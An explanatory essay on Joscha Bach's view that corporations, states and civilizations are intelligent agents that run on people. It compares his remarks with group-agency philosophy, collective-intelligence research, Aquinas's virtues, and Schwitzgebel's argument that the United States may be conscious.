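# Joscha Bach on corporations and civilizations as intelligent agents made of people

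## What does Bach claim about corporations and civilizations, and where does he say it?

Joscha Bach is a cognitive scientist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who studies the mind by trying to rebuild it in software. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, the podcaster Jim Rutt says Bach wrote *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, and created MicroPsi, a program architecture that models how emotion and motivation shape thinking. The speaker's page for Bach's lecture *Self Models of Loving Grace* lists earlier posts, including ones at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and Intel Labs.

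In scattered remarks over more than a decade, Bach has argued that large corporations are intelligent agents, as people are. In his view, a corporation has goals, acts on them, and thinks using the people it employs, somewhat as a person thinks using neurons. He describes governments, nations and whole civilizations in related terms. He is bluntest in a short video for Big Think (2017), where he says that corporations are "already intelligent agents in some sense", that they "borrow humans right now for their decision making", and that their goals differ from those of their staff. He has not set out the view in one full statement, so understanding it requires starting with a few ideas he uses everywhere and then reading the remarks themselves.

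### The ideas behind the claim

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a December 2018 lecture at the Chaos Communication Congress (a yearly hackers' conference in Germany), Bach defines intelligence more narrowly than most people do, as the ability to make models. He separates it from being smart, the ability to reach one's goals, and from being wise, the ability to pick the right goals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), he explains that a model consists of quantities that can each vary within some range and computable relationships that limit how they vary together. Given some values from outside, a good model predicts the next ones. His example in the lecture is a series of blips on the retina, which a crude model turns into a moving dot and a better one turns into people walking about a room.

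That definition doesn't require neurons or feeling, which helps his case a good deal. A firm that forecasts demand for its products has a model in this sense. Bach began with a somewhat different definition in 2015, when he called intelligence "a toolbox to reach a given goal", which is closer to what he later called being smart.

Bach borrows his definition of "agent" from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In episode 212 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2021, he called an agent "a controller with a set point generator". A thermostat is a controller without the generator. It has a sensor, a heater it can switch on, and a set point, which is the temperature somebody chose. It acts to shrink the gap between the room's temperature and the set point at the next moment, and it has no model of anything. An agent generates its own set points and tries to minimise something like the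 total gap over a long stretch of time. It needs a model to do this because the best move now may widen the gap for a while. Bach's example is a person who has to become uncomfortable first to be comfortable later.

In the same conversation, he said that when Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, acted on Germany's behalf, one could say that Germany was the agent. He qualified this by saying that an agent is "not necessarily a thing in the universe" but a class of models that observers use to interpret what they see. So when he called Germany an agent in 2021, he was at least partly saying that this is a useful way to describe it.

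Why should something made of people count as a candidate at all? Here Bach leans on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what its parts do and how they fit together, whatever the material. Take a chess program and run it on a ten-year-old laptop and on a new phone. The chips differ, and a physicist who measured every voltage in both would end up with two very different records. Yet both machines play the same move, and for the same reason. Bach (2025), in *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, makes this point about transistors and then about brains: if a neuron dies, the mind can recruit another and train it to do the job. Put "employee" for "neuron" and the distance to corporations looks short. Functionalism alone doesn't cover it, however. A functionalist could accept everything about the laptop and the phone and still deny that any actual company has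 the right organisation. (In the 2018 lecture Bach also gives the word a twist of his own, and uses it for the thesis that the world we experience is a dream which a physical brain generates.)

The last part of Bach's argument is a test for what is real. He told Rutt that "to be real means to be implemented", and on a 2022 podcast from Intel he said that a program is real "to the degree that it's implemented". He treats software as a pattern with causal power, not just a description of what the hardware is doing. To be implemented, the pattern must be carried out by something physical in a way that lets it drive behaviour and keep itself going. His favourite example is money, which began as a convention in people's heads and moved from coins to paper to computer accounts. He argues that computers could now run a stock market whatever anybody believed about it. Since the test comes in degrees,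 a company whose staff follow its procedures should be more real than one that consists only of a nameplate and a registry filing.

### The record from 2015 to 2026

- 2015: Bach, in *The Age Of The New Machines*, an essay for the website Edge, predicts that AI will at first take its motives from the organisations that use it.
- 2017: The Big Think video calls big corporations agents and adds that they are "not sentient".
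- December 2018: In the *Ghost in the Machine* lecture Bach says that civilizations have more intelligence than individuals, and describes a civilizational intellect whose substrate (the stuff that carries it out) is people and resources.
- 2020: In episode 101 of the Lex Fridman Podcast he describes God as the ideal form of a civilization, a superorganism that individuals form "as an intentional agent", and says that the Catholic Church used its mythology "to implement software on the minds of people".
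- April 2021: "In some sense the FDA is an AGI with humans in the loop", he tells the Future of Life Institute, meaning the US Food and Drug Administration and artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like breadth of ability.
- 2021: In Fridman's episode 212 Germany is an agent that acts through Merkel.
- 2023: In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083* he counts the chipmaker Intel as sentient, though not conscious.
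- 2023: Corporations are "actually animals that live in a large ecosystem", he says in episode 392 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and people still largely control them.
- June 2025: In the *Spiritual Worldview* interview he recommends looking at families, villages and nation states "from the perspective of their spirits", by which he means their software.
- By May 2026: "Money is actually an AI", he tells Rutt, one that strings eight billion "talking monkeys into a global intelligence".

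Bach's terms range from agents and animals to spirits. He uses "spirit" in a sense compatible with his account of controllers and models, and calls the position "cyber animism". Animism is the belief, common to many cultures, that spirits inhabit the living world, and Bach thinks that Western readers have mistranslated it. He proposes that animists were referring to software that organises itself. The cells of a body or a tree send each other messages, and a system that can do this can process information, as a computer can. Evolution favours message patterns that make trillions of cells behave as if they were one thing, and Bach calls such a pattern the organism's spirit. When the pattern breaks down, the software has crashed, and the cells survive for a while without an organism.

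Such software grows from a seed, unlike the software that programmers write. A tree grows this way, and so does a state, which starts with a few people who decide to found a government. The software also needs many layers of error correction because its parts are unreliable. Neurons, for example, tire and die. Bach says the name is "tongue in cheek". A spirit, in his account, is a pattern in physical matter, like a sound wave, and not a new physical force.

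Bach says "you could say" that society is software too, and Rome is his example of a society that has stopped running. He says the ghost of Roman civilization survives in English words and in the design of the United States, but it "doesn't run on people anymore", so it no longer controls any part of the physical world. When his interviewer, Jack Roycroft-Sherry, asked whether the patterns of societies are as real as those of organisms, Bach first talked about where an observer draws the boundary of a tree. He later said that a larger agent is real to the degree that its members act coherently.

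### Does he call them AIs?

Bach comes close to saying that corporations and states are AIs running on people. The FDA sentence comes nearest, but it concerns a single government agency, it opens with "in some sense", and he is making a point about institutions that never die. Shortly before it, the Future of Life Institute transcript gives his words as "the FDA being an AI that is sentient", but "sentient" may be a mishearing of "senescent", a word he had just used for ageing institutions.

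Bach's closest statement about corporations is in the Big Think video, where he says that most of the AIs we are going to build will be very intelligent systems such as corporations, not little robot vacuum cleaners. This reads more naturally as a prediction of what corporations will become once AI does their work. The closest match for "running on people" is the remark about Rome. The sentence paraphrases ideas that are his, but none of the ten statements contains it. He has talked on the record for many hours and may have said it somewhere else.

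Other people's wording is also easy to mistake for Bach's. Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Joscha Bach* quotes him as saying that it is "super dangerous" to make corporations more powerful. The article's writer, not Bach, then adds that corporations "operate much like agents do".

Bach said in a 2017 video that corporations are not sentient, but in 2023 he said that Intel is. He didn't define the word in the video, but by 2020 he was using "sentience" to mean the ability to make sense of the world and one's own place in it, with no mention of feeling. A company with a working model of its own legal position and business easily meets that definition. Bach probably changed what he meant by the word more than he changed his opinion of corporations, though he doesn't say so.

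The reliability of Bach's exact words depends on how each transcript was made. Rutt's 2026 transcript carries a notice that it is auto-generated. The transcripts of Fridman's episodes 101 and 212 have no such notice but also look machine-made. Both spell his name "Yosha", and the first quotes him as saying that a "New Yorker" cannot feel anything, where he surely said "neuron". The Jim Rutt Show describes its 2023 transcript as rough and asks readers to check it before quoting, so it is safer to paraphrase the Intel remark. According to the podcast, people typed the transcript of episode 392, but it still has errors ("anyone and Halliburton" is presumably "Enron and Halliburton"). Of the ten items, only the 2015 essay was written by Bach, and it is the only one that does not make the claim. It discusses corporations as users of AI.

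### Older versions of the idea

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty as its soul, magistrates as its joints, and reward and punishment as its nerves. The comparison to nerves is close to Bach's remark to Rutt that money is an artificial kind of dopamine for people and organisations. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described corporations, armies and bureaus as machines of flesh and blood in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He warned that people who hand their decisions to such machines, or to metal ones, will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. The computer scientist Danny Hillis answered the same Edge question as Bach in 2015. In his reply, *I Think, Therefore AI*, he called governments and corporations "semi-autonomous constructions" that people have been building for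 a long time.

The closest match for the paraphrase comes from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. In *Dude you broke the Future*, his talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2017, he spoke of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" and dated their arrival to somewhere between 1553 and 1844. The blogger Tim Boucher reproduces the passage. A repost of the Big Think (2017) item shows that Bach's video was online by 1 August 2017, so he did not take the idea from that talk. In *States, corporations, thinking machines*, presented at a conference of AI researchers, the political theorist David Runciman (2017) compared the three. His book *The Handover* (2023) argues that states and corporations are artificial agents, and that people gave them a great deal of control long before computers existed.

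Bach mostly contributes the underlying theory. Hobbes, and Runciman after him, start from politics and treat a state as an artificial person because people let it act in their name. Stross uses the past behavior of companies to guess how AI will behave. Bach starts from the individual mind, which he takes to be a pattern that many small parts carry out. On this view, a corporation is the same sort of thing one level up. When Roycroft-Sherry asked how well the analogy between a laptop's software and an organism's holds, Bach answered, "It's not a metaphor—it's the same thing." That answer was about organisms, and he speaks more loosely about societies.

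Still, Bach's claim is easier to refute than the others because it is more ambitious. It requires companies to have models and set points of their own, in a pattern that their staff carry out, while Stross's requires only that they behave like AIs. Bach's claim also explains why he says in the 2017 video that corporations borrow humans for their decisions "right now". If the organisation is what matters, something other than people could also carry out the pattern.

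## How can a corporation be an intelligent agent if people do its thinking?

Bach's fullest answer is a short passage about Intel, from his 2023 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show. He calls the company sentient, in his own sense of the word, because it has a good model of itself. Part of the model is legal, and the rest covers the company's actions, values and direction. He grants that people do most of the thinking, but he doesn't think this matters, because they have to submit to the roles they carry out. He says that in principle other information-processing systems could take over the same tasks one day, if they could make coherent enough models.

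An employee who orders silicon wafers for a chipmaker works with a forecast of demand, a budget, a list of approved suppliers and a limit on what she may sign for. She may privately think the forecast is far too optimistic, but she orders to it anyway or disputes it through whatever channel the company provides. When she leaves, her successor inherits the forecast, the budget and the limit, so the company keeps turning forecasts into orders in the same way. This also suggests that Intel's model of itself might depend on both its documents and the people who use them. Contracts and plans become part of a working model only when staff consult them, correct them and act on them.

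The weak point is that no job description covers the whole job. Trade unions have long protested by "work-to-rule", in which staff slow the business down by doing exactly what the written rules require. So a good part of a company's knowledge must depend on the habits and judgement of particular people. Bach could answer that neurons also have histories, and that a brain has to train a replacement too. That seems fair, but it makes replaceability a matter of degree. For example, a payroll clerk is much easier to replace than a chief chip architect.

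Bach doesn't think Intel is conscious. He defines consciousness as a real-time model of one's own attention and of what one is attending to, and he thinks Intel has no such model. Later in the conversation, however, he compares consciousness to the conductor of an orchestra, and he uses a national government to illustrate the same coordinating job. A company's management does something similar when it reviews what its divisions are working on and redirects them. This weakens his case against Intel being conscious, which may depend mostly on the fact that management does this over weeks or quarters rather than in real time.

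A remark Bach made on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 helps explain how thinking could be spread through a structure. He described the law as software that works largely by "exception handling". In programming, an exception is a case that a routine can't deal with, so it stops and passes the case to the routine that called it. Similarly, Bach said, people on the ground make decisions, and the level above gets involved only when something goes wrong. He added that this is expensive, since lawyers have an incentive to produce work for other lawyers.

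He was talking about law, but companies run in much the same way. A shop assistant gives an ordinary refund. An odd request goes to the manager, a threatened lawsuit goes to the legal department, and a very large threatened lawsuit reaches the board. The company responds to each case fairly consistently, even though people at the top don't know about most refunds and shop assistants don't need to know the legal strategy.

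### Is the company an agent, or only its members?

Responding consistently is not enough to make something an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates three conditions that he and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit set out in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has states that represent how things are, has other states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, guided by how it takes things to be. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. For a chipmaker, the belief would be a sales forecast, the desire a profit target, and the action an order for wafers.

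Many groups fail the test. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no shared beliefs or goals to act on. Workers on strike do act together, but List says the agents are still the individual workers. He counts firms and states as agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour well without doing so. Economists model a firm as something that maximises profit, and List remarks that such a firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. He then applies the general rule that if our best explanations require something, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

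List's position is stronger than the one Bach took in 2021, when he described an agent as a class of models that observers use. Bach's view was close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counted as an agent anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as one. List takes successful prediction only as evidence of agency, because he requires the three conditions to hold in the thing itself.

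List also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social hardware instead of electronic hardware. One important difference, he notes, is that a group agent consists of its members and can't act unless some of them do, whereas an AI system's designers only create it, and it may then run with little or no human input.

An example that philosophers call the discursive dilemma suggests that a firm's beliefs are more than its members' beliefs added up. Three directors have to decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the firm should build if and only if demand will hold up and the firm can afford the cost.

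| | Will demand hold up? | Can the firm afford it? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority believes that there will be demand, that the money is there, that these two conditions are enough to justify building, and that the firm shouldn't build. A firm that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself, and it couldn't act on all of its views at once.

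So the firm needs a procedure that does more than count votes question by question. The directors could vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but then the firm would build a factory that two of the three oppose. They could vote only on the conclusion, in which case the firm wouldn't build, but it would have no agreed reason to give its shareholders or to use in its next decision. Or they could let the chair decide, which restores consistency by turning the firm's view into one person's view.

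In extreme cases, a group can hold a view that none of its members share. Suppose the case for building rests on three premises, and each director rejects a different one. Every premise passes by 2 to 1, so a firm that reasons from its premises will build, although all three directors think it shouldn't. List points to formal results showing that the problem is general. A group's view on a question still depends on what its members think, but it can depend on their views about several questions at once.

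On the opposing view, only people act, and "the firm wants to build" is shorthand for what some managers, directors or shareholders want. An individualist can fully explain the three directors' decision about the factory by what each of them believes and the voting rule they follow, without adding a fourth mind. The example shows that the shorthand can be complicated, not that it's false. The debate continues. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) sets List and Pettit's theory against the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals align their intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist.

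Nothing happens in a firm unless a person (or by now a machine) does it, but nothing happens in a brain unless some cell does it, so the individualist's objection to corporate agents works equally well against minds. The test should be which explanation still holds when the parts are replaced. If a firm replaces its whole purchasing department and goes on buying in the same way, then the forecast, the targets and the rules explain its behaviour better than any buyer's psychology. If a new chief executive arrives and the firm starts pursuing completely different ends, the executive was probably the agent all along. Bach's emphasis on roles is useful because it turns a verbal dispute into one that could be checked company by company. A large chipmaker with decades of procedure behind it looks like a good candidate for an agent, unlike a start-up that does whatever its founder wants.

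### How intelligent is it?

Agency requires very little intelligence. Many animals and some fairly simple robots meet List's conditions for agency, so a company could meet them and still be rather stupid.

The best-known attempt to measure the intelligence of groups, *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), borrowed its method from IQ research. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can extract a single number, general intelligence or *g*, that accounts for much of this overlap. In individuals, *g* typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have a similar factor.

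The researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on a range of tasks. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions. Each study ended with a harder task. Groups in the first played draughts against a computer, and groups in the second designed a house, a garage and a pool with limited materials under strict building rules. One factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. It correlated with success on the final task at 0.52 in the first study and 0.28 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average IQ of a group's members correlated with that success at only 0.18 in each study, too weakly to distinguish from chance.

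On these figures, a group's ability is largely its own and not just the average of its members' abilities. In a 2014 follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues had 68 groups of four work either face to face or by text chat. In both settings, groups did better when their members were good at working out what other people were thinking.

Other researchers were less convinced. Bates and Gupta (2017) also found a strong common factor, accounting for up to half of the variation, but concluded that it came from the intelligence of the individual members. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six earlier samples and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor at all. *High-performing teams* (2024) describes work by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and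 not for tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity. This makes *c* harder to apply to companies, since boards rarely work on tasks like logic puzzles.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reached different conclusions in 2021. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-wrote, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how well a group worked together, followed by the skill of its individual members.

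In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups of two to six people. They found that *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for average IQ was only 0.06. That is surprisingly low, since earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28, but it rests on only five samples. They also reported that about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the effects being tested.

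Most worryingly, they found that every attempt to reproduce *c* that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Some of the independent teams used only three to five tasks, so they weren't repeating the original work exactly and could easily have missed a weak factor. Still, the result needs confirmation from outside this circle of researchers. More recently, in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with the same total numbers of people and groups as the 2021 paper. They argued that a three-part structure of collective memory, attention and reasoning fits the data better than the alternatives they tried, especially in groups that had had time to develop. This adds detail to the idea, but it comes from the same circle.

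Even if *c* is real, we can learn little about Intel from it, because the experiments mostly involved small groups working together for an hour or two. Such groups have no departments, hardly any written procedures and no successors to train, and Bach's argument depends on these things. The statistic also compares groups with other groups, so it could be 43 per cent even if every group did worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

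Two writers on the risks of AI have made that comparison between the group and its best member, the blogger Scott Alexander in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Both reject the idea that companies are already superintelligences, meaning minds far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. They argue that a company that hires more people gains more kinds of expertise and can do more things at once, but doesn't think more deeply. If a problem is beyond every physicist at the company, putting them all in one meeting probably won't solve it, and hiring a thousand more mediocre physicists won't either. The insight has to occur in somebody's head, and people can convey only a small part of what they are thinking to each other through speech and writing.

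A 1999 chess game offers a rough test. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves with advice from a few strong young players. Kasparov won in 62 moves, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd played far above the level of its typical member.

The best reply is that a group can think better without thinking more deeply, because a well-organised group can be more reliable than its best member. Suppose that each of the three directors is right about demand 70 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441. A majority vote is therefore right about 78 per cent of the time, more often than any one director. With 101 people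 who are each right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect in 1785. It depends on independent errors, so directors who read the same reports and defer to the same chief executive will gain much less. It also works only for questions that the members can more or less answer already, so a vote can't produce a proof that nobody has thought of.

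A company can also hold a model too large for any one person. No engineer could single-handedly design both a modern processor and the factory that makes it, because the work draws on optics, chemistry, circuit design, software and much else, and each specialist relies on results they couldn't have produced themselves. Alexander and Yudkowsky can accept this, since they already grant companies this breadth. They measure companies against a superintelligence, while Bach's Intel example requires only that the company make models. By his definition, the processor is good evidence that Intel is intelligent, and in its own field more capable than any one of its engineers. But it isn't evidence that Intel could have an idea too hard for any of them.

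## In what sense could a civilization be an agent?

Pooling knowledge doesn't help a company's staff much with an idea that is too hard for any of them. Bach thinks that a long enough tradition partly overcomes this limit. In the *Ghost in the Machine* lecture he says that nobody could work out even a Turing-complete language alone, meaning one that can express any computation a computer could carry out. Developing one took an intellectual tradition lasting at least a few hundred years. Each generation starts with the notation, proofs and instruments that earlier ones left behind, so a student can learn in a term what no single person could have invented in a lifetime.

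Bach calls the product of such a tradition a civilizational intellect, and describes it as "something like a global optimum of the modeling function". In plain words, it is the best model of the world that people could put together, with the knowledge in each field fitting the knowledge in the others. He compares it with a mind, part by part:

| | In a mind | In a civilization |
|---|---|---|
| What observes the universe | The mind | Society |
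| Substrate | Neurons and neurotransmitters | People and resources |
| Current binding state | Working memory | A generation |
| Self | What we think we are and want to happen | Culture |
| Consciousness | The contents of attention | Media |

A mind's binding state is the way its elements fit together at a given moment. Someone watching tennis, for example, joins the ball, the sound of the racket and the score into one scene. In a civilization, people have written down far more than anyone now remembers, and only the part that living people know and use can affect what the civilization does next. Culture is the civilization's self because it holds people's shared idea of who they are and what they want. The media pick out a few events and make them known throughout society, so they are its consciousness.

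Bach considers civilizations more intelligent than individuals, but says that individuals are often more intelligent than groups or whole generations, because groups and generations converge on a consensus. He points out that programmers can't agree on which language is best for which purpose, which is a relatively easy question. So when all the experts agree about something much harder, he suspects that something other than the search for truth produced their agreement.

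This fits Condorcet's result about majority votes, which depends on independent errors. If everybody copies the first person to answer, the group is right no more often than that person. A civilization can do better than its generations because it keeps the work of people who lost the argument or were ignored. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and most biologists ignored them. The paper survived in libraries, and in 1900 botanists who had reached similar results rediscovered it.

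Bach's suspicion of consensus is too sweeping. In the same lecture, he praises mathematics as a universal code library with one version and no central maintainers. Mathematicians agree on an enormous amount, mostly because anyone with enough training can check a proof. Agreement is more suspicious when nobody can check the claim.

Bach also admits that the unbroken tradition he has in mind "doesn't really exist in human history". Every few hundred years, he says, a revolution drives out the scholars and burns the libraries. A couple of generations later, people try to rebuild the intellect and make mistakes in its foundations. He calls these mistakes scars, and blames them for our difficulty in understanding the self, consciousness and the mind. So his comparison describes an ideal that real civilizations have approached only temporarily.

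### How many agents become one

A body of models doesn't want anything, so it isn't yet an agent. To explain how a group of people comes to want something, Bach turns to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Catholic philosopher. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Artificial Consciousness and the Nature of Reality* (2020) and The Jim Rutt Show's *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence* (2023), he reads Aquinas's seven virtues as policies, or rules for how an agent should behave. The first four suit any rational agent, even a sociopath. Faith, love and hope allow separate agents to merge into a larger one, which Bach calls a next-level agent. Suppose that forty families want to found a town in an empty valley:

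| Virtue | The policy, as Bach reads it | In founding the town |
|---|---|---|
| Temperance | Regulate yourself well. | Each family makes its grain last the winter. |
| Justice | Regulate your dealings with others well. | Neighbours share the stream by an agreed rule. |
| Prudence | Choose the right goals and sensible ways to reach them. | The families build above the flood line, although the riverbank is flatter. |
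| Courage | Act on your models. | Having judged that the land is good, they sell their farms and go. |
| Faith | Commit yourself to the larger agent. | They accept the town meeting's decisions even when it outvotes them. |
| Love | Find others who serve the same agent, and serve it with them. | A carpenter mends a stranger's roof for nothing, because both want the town to last. |
| Hope | Invest in the larger agent before it can repay you. | They dig a well and lay out a school while the town is still a field. |

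The first four virtues alone could leave people stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes. Say the town needs thirty families to survive, and any family that moves to a failed town loses its savings. Each family does best to stay home if it expects most of the others to stay, and to go if it expects them to go. Either expectation comes true if all the families share it. Game theorists call both outcomes Nash equilibria, because no family could do better by changing only its own decision. Prudent and courageous families could end up in either, but faith, love and hope move them to the better one.

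The example may also explain why Bach described the last three virtues differently in the two conversations. In 2020 he said that nobody can rationally deduce them, although they make sense once you assume them and work out what would happen. In 2023 he said that Aquinas had derived them logically. Both descriptions could be fair, because a single family can't deduce that it should go, but somebody designing the town can work out which policies its founders will need.

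Once the town exists, people start to ask what it needs, and each answers from their own mental model of it. Bach described this mechanism in 2018, in reply to a question after his lecture. He said that apparent hive minds are people who each think on their own as if they were the group. In 2026 he gave Rutt the example of a family, whose members think about what the family needs them to do as well as what they want from it. If enough people have similar models and keep correcting one another, they can pursue aims that outlast any of them.

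Bach concludes that a god is a software agent that people run by deciding to serve it together. He treats the spirit of a nation or a family the same way, and notes that serving one can require things that bring a person no pleasure. By 2026 he was calling the gods of polytheism "multi-mind selves", and using "God" for the best agent that people could form together, not for a creator. By his test of reality, a rain god is real to the extent that serving it leads people to build temples and share out the harvest, but it has no power over the rain.

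Rutt objected in 2023 that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had shared purposes too. The seven policies explain how a next-level agent forms, and an invading army could follow most of them. Only prudence, meaning choosing the right goals, would rule out the invasion, and people who serve a terrible cause usually think they have chosen well. Bach later answered Rutt that one can check whether people who claim to serve a higher purpose are harming or helping those around them.

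### Is this what Aquinas meant?

Bach's first four policies are fairly close to what Aquinas called the cardinal virtues, but the other three depart from Aquinas's text. In the *Summa Theologiae*, his survey of theology, Aquinas gives three reasons for calling faith, hope and charity (his word for this kind of love) theological virtues. They direct people to God, only God gives them, and people know of them only through revelation in scripture. The third reason contradicts Bach, who told Fridman that it was a misunderstanding to think God has to tell us about these virtues.

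The two men also hope for different things. Daniel Grasso describes the goal of hope in Aquinas as final happiness in union with God in the next life. This God already exists and doesn't depend on anyone's hope, whereas the settlers' town will exist only if they build it.

In a passage of the *Summa* that is closer to Bach's idea, Aquinas observes that a hand will take a blow to protect the body, and that a good citizen will risk death for the state. He uses this to argue that creatures naturally love God more than themselves, because God is the good of the whole universe. He doesn't suggest that creatures together form God, as citizens form a state. So the three policies are Bach's own and have to rest on his reasoning about groups.

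### Does a civilization have goals of its own?

By Bach's definition, an agent generates its own targets and uses a model to steer towards them. Much of what looks like a civilization's purpose could come about without either. Suppose ten towns store different amounts of grain, and a famine empties the seven with the smallest stores. Only the towns that happened to have enough remain. A visitor a century later would find large stores in every town and might conclude that the region had aimed at this. An agent, by contrast, would have filled its granaries beforehand because it expected a famine.

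In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) remarks that nobody really desires climate change and that nobody could cause it alone. Bach said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if he stayed home because he thought people should fly less, every plane would still take off, so caring about the outcome gives him little reason to change what he does. His remedy is a government, which he describes as an agent that changes people's incentives so that what is best for each person is also good for everyone, for example by making flights more expensive.

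That makes a state a good candidate for an agent, but humanity has no such government. In the same conversation, Bach compared humanity's situation to a giant machine tumbling down a hill while people press buttons without knowing what they do. He was even blunter in 2018, when a listener asked whether the AI race was humanity's search for a replacement for monotheism. "Humanity does not want anything, only individuals want something," he replied, and he added that a single person's self is a simplified story too. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with the first part of his lecture, where he described society as observing the universe and culture as holding what society wants to happen.

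Sandberg is more optimistic. He defines a civilization as a cohesive, long-lasting social structure whose parts coordinate closely, and which changes its environment in an organised way for reasons that persist. He considers the objection that humanity may behave like a gas, whose molecules move in complicated ways but whose pressure follows simple laws. Laws of economics and ecology might likewise fix what humanity does, whatever its members intend. He replies that small events sometimes change the whole. In 1944, for instance, a particular group of delegates at Bretton Woods set up the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. This is a good answer to the claim that fixed laws determine history, but it doesn't show that civilization was an agent, only that the delegates were.

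His account of how humanity became greener is better evidence. Scientists noticed environmental risks, activists and intellectuals publicised them, and national and international organisations debated them and responded with laws and treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. People in many countries shared a forecast of harm and changed their behaviour because of it, which selection alone could not have brought about.

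Sandberg still calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because its institutions have too little control over what states do. Humanity seems to act as an agent occasionally, on particular problems, and a working state most of the time. The case for calling something like "Western civilization" an agent is weaker than for either, because it has no assembly or treasury and nobody can sign a treaty for it.

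### Could a civilization be conscious?

In 2018 Bach called media the consciousness of a civilization, and in 2023 he denied that Intel is conscious. But Intel's staff meetings and internal newsletters make a few matters known throughout the company, as he had said media do for a civilization. If that were enough for consciousness, Intel would be conscious too.

The two statements are compatible only if "consciousness" means less in the first. Later in the 2018 lecture, Bach distinguishes access consciousness, the memory of using one's attention, from reflexive consciousness, the memory of turning attention on itself in order to train it. Newspapers give a society a record of what it attended to, but in 2023 Bach required something closer to reflexive consciousness, a model of attention itself. So it is best to read his 2018 comparison as one of function, which doesn't imply that a civilization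 feels anything.

Social media comes closer to Bach's 2023 criterion than a newspaper does, because a list of trending topics is a crude real-time model of what users are attending to, and it affects what they attend to next. But in 2020 he called Twitter a global brain without any inhibition, "caught in a permanent seizure".

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, defends a much stronger conclusion, that the country may literally have experiences over and above those of its citizens. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most would grant that rabbits are conscious, and Schwitzgebel argues that they should say the same of aliens who behave like us but have very different bodies. He imagines "Antarean antheads", which look like woolly mammoths and converse very well,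 but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The antheads love Shakespeare's plays, although no single insect knows anything about them. Anyone who accepts that antheads are conscious also accepts that a conscious being can consist of many separate animals.

Schwitzgebel then asks what brains have that the United States lacks, and he estimates that the two have similar amounts of internal communication. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one in 300 of the signals from those cells counts as information passing between people, the total is 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300, or 10¹⁴. He agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. But the country also responds to attacks, watches for asteroids,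 counts its population and announces its positions to other countries, and he thinks it does such things at least as intelligently as a small mammal. He adds that humanity as a whole may not act as a unit enough to be conscious, so his argument supports conscious countries better than a conscious global civilization.

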